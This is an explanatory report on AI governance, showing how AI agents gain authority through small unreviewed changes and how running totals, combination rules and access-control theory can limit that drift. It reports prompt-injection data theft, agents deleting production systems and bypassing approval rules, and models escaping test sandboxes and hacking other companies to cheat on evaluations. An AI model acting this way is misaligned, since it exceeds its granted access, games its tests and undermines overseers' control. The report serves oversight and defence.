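# Stopping AI agents from gaining capabilities through small unreviewed steps

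## AI agents, their authority and the thresholds for review

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task in several steps with limited human direction. While a chatbot can explain how to chase an overdue invoice, an agent can open the mailbox, find the invoice, check it against the order and write to the supplier. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and office work, and often give an agent a narrow job at first and expand it later.

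Each addition to an AI agent's capabilities can be small enough to pass without a review. After enough additions, the agent has a combination of capabilities that nobody has assessed as a whole. This is a problem in AI governance, the field concerned with how companies and governments control AI systems. A similar, older problem exists in environmental law, where developers can submit a large building project to the regulator in small pieces.

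### What makes a system an agent

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading AI companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by whether the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also found no consensus when it wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but it found common features: some independent planning and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal set by a user. IMDA published the framework in January 2026 and updated it in May with new practices and case studies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

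Most current agents are built around a language model. The model receives instructions, and often a memory of earlier work, and produces text. Software called the harness turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Unlike a model answering a single prompt, an agent repeats the cycle until it finishes the task or something stops it.

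### Tools, permissions and autonomy

An agent's authority consists of its tools, permissions and autonomy. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer. A permission determines what the agent may do with a tool and with which data, for example whether it may only read a database or also change it.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, gives an example in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* that shows how the parts of authority differ. A personal assistant has access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail. It only needs to read messages, but its plugin can also send them. An attacker emails the user a message containing hidden instructions (prompt injection), and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. OWASP lists a remedy for each part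 of authority. The developer could choose a plugin that cannot send, which removes the tool; log the assistant in with read-only access, which removes the permission; or require the user to press "send" on every draft, which reduces the autonomy.

Even the people who grant permissions can find it hard to see what they allow. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, describes a coding agent doing routine work for a company called PocketOS. The agent used an access token meant for managing internet domains, but the token also allowed it to destroy live data. The agent deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds.

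Autonomy is how much an agent does, and for how long, without a person approving or watching. IMDA distinguishes four arrangements:

- a person directs and approves every step;
- the person and the agent work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before making a payment;
- the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as before deleting a database;
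- the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

IMDA adapted this scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, who grade autonomy by the role left to the user. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an agent's place on the scale depends on how someone has configured the system, and in some coding agents a single setting switches off the requests for permission. This raises the agent's autonomy without changing its tools, so an inventory of those tools would not show the change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that an agent gains autonomy only when outside direction becomes rarer or weaker.

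### The same permissions with a better model

An agent's authority is separate from the skill of its underlying model. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil uses two five-level scales, one for what a system can technically do and one for what the company allows it to do. One of its systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can work at level four, planning and carrying out the whole repair alone, but the company holds it at level three, where a person approves the consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks itself, but ExxonMobil restricts it to giving advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

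In both cases the company kept authority below skill. The gap can also change when skill rises and authority stays the same. A weak model with permission to email suppliers can send reminders. A stronger model with the same permission may be able to negotiate over several days, or carry out a convincing deception if an attacker gains control of the agent. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, observe that changes to an agent can expand the effects it can have "under an unchanged grant", and they include switching models among the changes that can make an old authorisation out of date.

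Models improve quickly enough for this to matter while a single agent is in use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The tasks are mostly in software, so the rate may not apply to office work.

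A better model can also make an agent safer, since it may misread fewer invoices and call fewer tools by mistake. Zhang and Zhang argue that competence is evidence of how well an agent is likely to use its authority, but not evidence that it will resist an attacker's instructions. Wang and colleagues found that the same model on the same task can fail differently under different configurations, so a reviewer has to look at the model and its authority together.

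### Why overseers use thresholds

A step is one change to an agent's authority or to its underlying model. A full review assesses the whole agent as it stands before someone approves a change. It takes time from people who understand the model, the connected systems and the business. Most changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions or giving it one more folder of public documents, do not need one. If every such change required a full review, reviewers would soon approve them without reading them, and the team would have good reason to avoid asking for approval.

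Overseers therefore set a review threshold, the size of change at which a full review becomes compulsory. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, define a threshold as a simple decision rule for giving more scrutiny to anything that exceeds a fixed value on some measure. They give two reasons for thresholds, with examples from American law. Thresholds spare some organisations a burden, as when businesses with revenue under $500,000 a year are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. They also direct attention to where it is most needed, as when the Federal Reserve more closely supervises banks with assets of $250 billion or more. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting a risk.

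Both groups also see weaknesses in thresholds. Risk usually rises gradually, while a threshold is a sharp cutoff, and what people can measure is often only a proxy for the risk. Bommasani and colleagues warn against letting an organisation decide alone whether a rule applies to it, because many organisations concluded that they had nothing to report under an earlier AI rule in New York. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to create an incentive for artificially low estimates. A company that scores changes to its own agents is exposed to both problems.

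To score a change, the company also needs a baseline, an earlier state of the agent to measure the change from. The company could use the agent as it was yesterday or as it was at the last full review.

### An invented example: the invoice agent

Suppose a company has an agent that reads the invoice inbox and drafts replies, which an employee checks and sends. The company gave this version a full review. It then makes eight changes, in the order below, and scores each one against the agent as it was just before that change. Any single change that scores 10 or more needs a full review. The scores are invented.

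| Step | What the agent gains | What grows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier database | Tools and permissions | 4 |
| 2 | Web browsing | Tools | 5 |
| 3 | Sending email without approval | Permissions and autonomy | 6 |
| 4 | Payments up to 500 dollars | Tools and permissions | 6 |
| 5 | Lasting memory | Tools | 3 |
| 6 | A newer model | Skill, with authority unchanged | 6 |
| 7 | The power to start helper agents | Tools and autonomy | 5 |
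| 8 | Unattended overnight work | Autonomy | 5 |

No change scores more than 6, so the company reviews none of them, although the scores add up to 40.

Each score is easy to defend. IMDA's factors for judging an agent's risk include its access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether someone can reverse what it does. Sending email and making payments rate as risky on these factors because the company cannot recall a message or easily recover money. A $500 limit keeps the payment score down. Web browsing exposes the agent to pages that an attacker may have written.

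Lasting memory scores lowest because it seems to affect nothing outside the agent. Zhang and Zhang point out that text from an email or a web page can enter an agent's memory and steer its later actions, which is a reason for more caution. The newer model at step 6 is also easy to underrate, because the list of permissions stays the same. Helper agents can be rated separately or as part of the combined system. In ExxonMobil's data system, each component rated level three for capability while the combined system rated level four, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that assessors should rate the combination.

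By the end of the sequence, the agent can pay a supplier overnight based on an email, when nobody is available to object, but the only full review covered an earlier version that drafted replies.

### Three ways the sequence could come about

A reader cannot tell from the record of eight approvals why the agent's capabilities grew. A manager may have wanted the agent to handle invoices from start to finish, known that a single proposal would score well above 10, and deliberately submitted it in parts over several months. The threshold would have created the incentive to do this, much as Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to encourage low estimates.

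Unplanned drift can happen without such a manager. The purchasing team asks for the supplier database, the accounts team is tired of approving small payments, and the IT department replaces the model when a better one comes out. Everyone has a sensible reason, but nobody is thinking about the agent that results. Users' habits add to the drift. Anthropic found that people gave its coding agent, Claude Code, more autonomy as they gained experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

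Expanding an agent's authority in small steps is good engineering practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises operators to do this one step at a time, separately for each class of action, and to keep requiring confirmation before destructive operations. This lets a team see how the agent handles each increase before trusting it further. It also leaves a record of small approvals much like the one a manager evading review would leave, so small steps are weak evidence of bad faith.

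An agent can also expand its own authority. Zhang and Zhang describe agents that keep lessons from past work, acquire new skills and tools, and delegate to other agents. In their example, a user authorises a coding agent to diagnose a failed test. The agent later stores untrusted output as a reusable rule, swaps a local test for one that uses the network, or hands the next phase to a helper that releases software. If the original permission remains in force, the changed agent keeps it, although the user assessed only the earlier version. This can result from an attack or be a side effect of the agent getting better at its task. The invoice agent could do something similar after steps 5 and 7 by saving a note that a certain supplier's invoices need no checking and passing it to its helpers. The company would not score this change because nobody would file a request for it.

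These causes can operate together, and the finished agent may be equally powerful whichever produced it. A rule against evasion would apply only to the manager, and only if someone could prove the manager's intent. To address drift, someone has to keep count of the approved changes. If an agent expands its own authority, the company has to detect the changes before it can count them.

Environmental law faced a similar problem earlier. A developer can propose a long road as several short ones, or build a housing estate a few plots at a time, and each part may look too minor to need an assessment. Lawyers call this segmentation when it prevents anyone from assessing the full effect. But many neighbouring projects are separate, and a regulator could not keep up if it had to assess every small project together with everything around it. Courts and legislators therefore had to decide when to judge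 small changes together.

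## How agents gain authority between reviews

Real agents have gained authority much as the invented invoice agent did. The evidence comes from public incident records, user surveys and experiments, and usage data Anthropic has published about its own products. Most of it concerns coding agents, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

### Permissions that outgrow their purpose

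Wang and colleagues, whose study includes the PocketOS deletion, drew their 695 incidents from two public repositories, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 candidates against the news reports behind them. They dropped 255 because the system was not an agent, it had caused no actual failure, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. They also screened 280 records that the search had not returned and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If that sample is typical, the search missed more than 200 relevant incidents.

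The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, and one incident could count under several. To test the definitions, two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents. Their kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement and equal 1 when coders always agree, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the types. The researchers also coded the incidents for autonomy, finding that the user took part in each of the agent's actions in 453 incidents and the agent took the lead in the other 242.

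Two of the types relate directly to slow growth. In "overextension of delegated authority" (44 incidents), permissions or decisions delegated for one purpose gradually extend to broader activities, and nobody renews or narrows them when conditions change. In "accumulated behavioral drift" (56 incidents), an agent's behaviour moves away from its intended role, or from what the user now wants, over repeated use. In one example of drift, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to lower prices and give away goods, and it set prices to zero and bought a live fish before the business went broke. The agent needed no new permissions to do this, so checking a list of its permissions would not have revealed the drift.

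A case of overextension happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to Wang and colleagues, who rely on an AIAAIC entry, an engineer assigned Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the elevated access the engineer held for their own role. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but the inherited access let Kiro bypass that rule. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, which took an AWS service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. At least one similar disruption had happened in the preceding months, but Amazon tightened its review rules only after this one.

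Kiro gained the engineer's access all at once when the engineer handed over the task, although the definition of overextension describes gradual growth. Nobody had to propose a change to the agent, so a review threshold for proposed changes would not have applied.

### Convenience

When a coding agent asks for approval before it acts, as Claude Code did by default on all plans until August 2026, the user can approve one command or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. The second option takes no longer and prevents many later interruptions, so a user who wants to get on with the work has a reason to choose it. The agent then keeps the permission after the work ends.

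Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% of users allowed every command outright. Another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which looks narrower but is essentially equivalent, because a program can issue almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

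An agent can gain autonomy through a change in its settings, without a new product. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) singles out the point at which the user stops approving each step and reviews only the finished result. A flaw can then reach shared systems before anyone checks for it.

### Approval fatigue

Users who leave approval requests turned on may stop reading them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.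 Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

More than three quarters of the same people said that they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and almost all were more willing to grant read-only access. This is sensible for any single request, but a series of modest requests then gets the least scrutiny. The respondents were volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media, who described their own habits. Salerno and colleagues think that the reported share who have become less careful is probably an underestimate.

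Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. The high approval rate alone proves little, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% refused after they had already seen 50 or more requests.

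The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, though the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to support "auto mode", in which an automated classifier, rather than the user, judges the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

An agent can gain lasting authority because its user is tired. If the user keeps approving the same kind of request, software that treats past approvals as a preference may stop requiring the agent to ask. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against inferring preferences this way, since repeated approval may reflect habit or a deadline rather than growing trust.

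Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can review them, so the person starts to rely on shortcuts, such as accepting an explanation because it reads well. The person also gets less practice at the work the agent now does and becomes worse at noticing mistakes. If developers then train the agent on user approvals, they may reward it for producing confident summaries that are easy to approve, which weakens scrutiny further.

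The paper also addresses the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. It argues that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. This difference may make adaptation harder, but it does not show that adaptation will fail. As a position paper, it draws on earlier research into automation and does not measure the training loop it describes.

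### Trust earned on easy tasks

An agent that handles small tasks well gives its user a reason to check less. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they supervise an agent less after it has performed reliably. This becomes a problem when the user keeps the same settings for a harder task, on which the agent has no record.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Part of the rise may come from users changing a default they never liked. Selection may also contribute, since the data covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user.

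Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something needs correcting. That is evidence against the idea that experienced users stop supervising. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People were therefore following the work, but the figures don't measure whether they would catch a dangerous action in time.

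People are also less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Users can have good reason to trust an agent more. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. A user who relaxes supervision for that reason may be right to do so for the current task, but has usually not checked everything else the agent can access.

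A fatal accident in 2016 shows how good performance can lead people to supervise a system less. Wang and colleagues count Tesla's Autopilot as an agent and include the death of a driver who had used it regularly for months and praised it in videos. The system was engaged for 37 minutes of his last trip, and he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The rules still required him to supervise, so the car's autonomy had not formally increased.

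### Temporary access that stays

A team often gives an agent extra access for one job, such as a login for a database it has to repair. The login may stay in place after the job ends because removing it takes effort and might break something, and leaving it causes no visible problem. The person who granted it may also have moved to other work. Months later, the agent can still use the login for a task that person never had in mind.

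An agent can keep its access even after someone tries to withdraw it. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning content from GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because it was working from a stored copy. More than 20,000 repositories remained retrievable, including some that held passwords or similar secrets.

Broad access also lets an agent do more than the user meant. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others too. Its permissions allowed these changes, so checking only for forbidden actions would not have caught them.

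### Supplier updates

An agent's supplier can change how autonomous it is without the customer asking. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. It did not change defaults that customers had set themselves, and for the time being it let large organisations choose whether to switch. Other customers received a notice. For users who had been approving each action by hand, a classifier now made that decision.

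The update may still have reduced the risk. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The comparison covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways. Auto mode also adds a safeguard for users who had been bypassing the checks altogether. But a company that had approved the agent because an employee confirmed every action would need to review it again.

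Old permissions can also persist under a new default. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules users have written, such as one that allows any Python program to run, but leaves them in the settings. They take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

### A new model under old permissions

A replacement model gets its predecessor's permissions, as at step 6 of the invoice example, because permissions usually belong to an account, a settings file or an access token. The team may test whether the new model does the job better without checking what else it could do with the same access.

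*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that government agencies buying advanced models require a reassessment after "material changes in model performance". A large improvement would trigger a reassessment, but the buyer would have to decide what counts as material.

There is less measured evidence for this route than for fatigue. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and ambition mattered as well as the models. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout. But turn length only measures how long an agent works, and a better model might do more damage in the same time. To isolate the model's effect, researchers would have to compare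 an agent before and after a change of model, with its permissions held constant.

### Agents that gain access themselves

All these routes involve a person or company changing something, even if only by clicking. But in 2026 two leading AI companies disclosed cases in which models gained access that nobody had given them. On 21 July OpenAI reported that models had escaped from an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. According to CSIS, the models reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

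CSIS cites a timeline in which models in training had begun using shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat weeks earlier, after they were accidentally given impossible tasks. OpenAI noticed when this caused an outage, fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. OpenAI had treated the first episode as a fault to fix, but it was also a warning about what the models could do together.

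Anthropic has disclosed four cases of its own. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that the company found the first three, which it described in late July, by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed the models had internet access. The scan missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for the evaluator METR. That batch contained a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system.

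The break-ins at other organisations all happened in tests of hacking ability, where breaking into systems was part of the task. The earlier cheating at OpenAI happened in training, and nobody had told those models to hack. These cases show that models can expand their own access, but they are weak evidence of how often an office agent would try. A milder version occurs in everyday work. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The programmer could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. Agents often look for another way after a refusal, and this can be harmless.

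### How common it is, and how often someone intends it

The 44 cases of overextension make up about 6% of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, but this is not an estimate of how often overextension happens. Public repositories depend on what journalists and others choose to report. They may overrepresent severe incidents and consumer products, and they rarely include failures that a company caught internally. Nobody knows how many agents were in use without incident, so the rate cannot be calculated. An agent that has gained far more authority than anyone reviewed, but has so far done nothing wrong, would not appear in the repositories.

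Public documents about agents rarely make clear how an agent can be stopped or how to recover from its mistakes. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 such documents, including 46 research papers, chosen for their technical detail. The agent's access to tools was clear in 40, the points where a person or a rule could stop it in only 6, and ways to recover from a mistake in 2. Developers may have controls they do not describe, so these numbers measure only what outsiders can see.

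Motive is even harder to establish. Wang and colleagues deliberately classified incidents by observable events rather than inferred intentions, so their 44 cases cannot be divided into accidents and evasions. Anthropic's usage data record which settings people chose, but not why. Salerno and colleagues asked programmers how they answer an agent's requests, not whether a manager has split a proposal to avoid a review. A manager who had done so would have little reason to admit it in a survey.

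## Why a threshold on each step does not limit the total

A review threshold limits the size of each step but not the number of steps. If a company reviews only steps that score T or more, n smaller steps can add almost n × T without review. With a threshold of 10, eight steps of 9.9 would add 79.2. The eight changes to the invoice agent added 40.

Lowering the threshold would make the company review more changes but would still not limit the total. At a threshold of 5, the company would review six of the eight changes, but a manager who wanted to avoid review could split the next proposal into steps of 4.

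### Measuring from the last full review

The company can limit unreviewed growth by changing the baseline. It keeps a running total of all the scores since the last full review, including the step now proposed. When the total reaches T, the company carries out a full review and resets the total to zero. Unreviewed growth then stays below T, however many steps there are. With a threshold of 10, the invoice agent gets three reviews:

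| Step | What the agent gains | Score | Running total | Full review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier database | 4 | 4 | No |
| 2 | Web browsing | 5 | 9 | No |
| 3 | Sending email without approval | 6 | 15 | Yes |
| 4 | Payments up to 500 dollars | 6 | 6 | No |
| 5 | Lasting memory | 3 | 9 | No |
| 6 | A newer model | 6 | 15 | Yes |
| 7 | The power to start helper agents | 5 | 5 | No |
| 8 | Unattended overnight work | 5 | 10 | Yes |

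Each review uses up at least 10 points, so changes worth 40 points can trigger at most four reviews. A manager also gains nothing by splitting a proposal, because the parts add up to the same score. This only works if the company records every part. If it rounds very small changes down to zero, people can again add as many as they like without a review.

The running total limits how much authority the agent can gain between reviews, but it doesn't cap the agent's overall authority. Reviewers might approve all eight changes, leaving the agent as powerful as it would have been without the running total. Even then, someone would have considered its email, payments, memory and helpers together before it started working overnight.

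### Permissions that are dangerous together

A running total gives a permission the same weight whatever else the agent can do, but some permissions are much more dangerous in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use prompt injection to make it hand over the data, as in OWASP's example of the mailbox assistant.

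The attack works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow. The attack fails if any one of the three permissions is missing, because then the attacker cannot reach the agent, there is nothing to steal, or the agent cannot send the data out.

Willison lists successful attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Suppliers usually fixed them quickly by blocking the route that let data out. They cannot do this for a customer who combines tools from several suppliers, which is how the dangerous set usually comes together. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 121 take in outside content, 149 reach private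 data and 89 can send data over the network. Only two did all three, so someone checking one server at a time would almost never see the complete set.

The invoice agent could read private data and outside email from the start, but an employee sent its replies. Step 3 let the agent send them itself, which completed the set. The running total was then 15, so a company with a threshold of 20 would have missed it. Even a threshold of 10 might be too high. Willison points out that a tool that can request a web address can leak data, because the agent can put the data in the address. If the browser from step 2 can open any address, the set was already complete at that step, when the total was 9.

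The company could score each permission in light of the others and give step 3 a score far above 6. But the scorer would then have to consider the whole agent at every step, which a threshold is supposed to make unnecessary.

A combination rule is cheaper. It requires a full review when certain permissions come together, whatever the size of the last step. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes a similar approach by counting properties instead of adding scores. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these:

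- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs a person's approval or another reliable check. The original invoice agent met this rule because an employee checked every message before it went out.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, since it covers payments and deletions as well as messages. Willison objected, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), that the rule treats an agent as safe if it reads untrusted content and can change things but cannot access anything private, even though a hostile web page could make that agent do damage. Meta warns that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, and that users may confirm a warning without thinking. Most of the testers did this in Anthropic's experiment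 with dangerous commands. Because the rule applies to a single session, a company would also have to treat memory that persists between sessions as untrusted input.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses a very small example to prove that permissions can be safe separately but unsafe together. A forbidden outcome requires two permissions, so an agent is unsafe only if it has both, and checking each permission separately, however carefully, will not reveal this. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. For example, *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) dealt with networks of individually accredited systems that could pass data improperly once connected.

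Spera's more useful result is a way to check for dangerous combinations of permissions. In the paper's formal model, removing a permission never makes a safe agent unsafe. A reviewer can therefore identify every dangerous agent by checking whether its permissions include any set on a finite list of the smallest dangerous sets. Compiling the list can take a great deal of computation, but the company can do it in advance. The company also needs to know how the permissions interact, which is harder to work out for a language model than in a formal model.

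Joint dependencies are common in ordinary work. Spera examined 900 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless. For example, an agent booking travel needs both flight and hotel results before it can find the cheapest package.

### Working out where a permission can lead

A combination rule covers only the combinations someone has thought of. A more general check would determine, from everyone's current permissions and the rules for passing them on, whether a particular right can ever reach someone who did not have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no procedure can do this for every system.

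Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access, such as a file. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, changes the table. For example, the owner of a file can use a command to let someone else read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell where it was missing.

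Harrison and colleagues showed that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each row represents a position on the tape, the rights represent the symbols and the machine's state, and the commands carry out its moves. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No procedure can decide for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so none can decide for every table whether the right will leak. According to Purdue University's lecture notes, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the result holds even if people only add rights. An agent whose authority only grows is in a similar situation.

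The question can be answered under tighter rules. Harrison and colleagues gave a procedure for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they considered such systems too simple to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected an error in the original account of how hard this case is. A procedure also exists if nobody can create new users, programs or files, but the time it needs probably grows exponentially with the size of the system.

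*A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) presented a more practical restriction, which became known as the take-grant model. It represents the system as a network whose arrows show which rights each party holds over the others. *Analysis of access in the Take-Grant model* (2012) explains that the "take" right lets a party acquire another's rights, and the "grant" right lets it give its own rights to another. Amazon's coding agent Kiro did something like taking when it inherited an engineer's access, and the invoice agent would be granting if it let a helper make payments. To see whether a right can spread, a reviewer looks for chains of take and grant rights. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that the time needed for this check grows only in proportion to the size of the system, even if the parties can create any number of new objects.

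Harrison and colleagues said that their 1976 impossibility result leaves room for proofs about particular systems, so a company may still be able to check its own agent. A company with a fixed list of accounts, tools and rules for delegation can trace where each permission could go.

Agents that create other agents are harder to check. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes agents that divide a task among sub-agents, which may delegate further, in a sequence that nobody fixes in advance. If these agents can also pass on permissions under flexible rules, they start to resemble the general case. The company can avoid this by keeping the rules simple. If sub-agents can get permissions only from the agent that creates them, and only ones that agent already holds, then all the sub-agents together can never hold more permissions than the original agent.

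Knowing which permissions an agent can obtain is also different from knowing what it will do with them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, proves that no checker can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will stay within a fixed set of permissions on every input. Software around the agent can still block a forbidden action when the agent attempts it, so a company does not need to predict the action to stop it. Blocking forbidden actions does not prevent data theft when the agent is allowed both to read the data and to send the email.

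These results are another reason not to rely on the size of a step. The power to start helpers scores only 5, but if the delegation rules allow it, an agent could use it to pass the power to make payments to any number of new agents.

### Small losses that pass every test

An agent can also get worse in small steps. Suppose the invoice agent handles 99% of invoices correctly, and the company accepts any update that is no more than one percentage point worse than the last version. If ten updates in a row each lower that share by half a point, all ten pass and it falls to 94%, so the agent fails on six invoices in every hundred instead of one.

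Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether it could also happen with medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a procedure agreed in advance, without a new review each time, but had not specified how to decide which updates to allow.

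Feng and colleagues simulated software that detects a disease. They measured its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it raised one measure without lowering the other by more than five points. They compared six approval policies and ran each simulation 50 times.

In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the two measures swapped with each update. Every update was acceptable compared with the one before, but both measures gradually fell. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final approved version under four of the policies. Specificity was almost the same.

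| What the policy compares an update with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it keeps the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the last approved version led to a loss of about seven points in the first simulation. Comparing it with the first version prevented this loss but did badly in the second simulation. The first version was weak, so later versions could lose much of what they had gained and still look better than the first. The policy that used only the first version approved about 43 versions on average, while the policy that used every approved version approved three.

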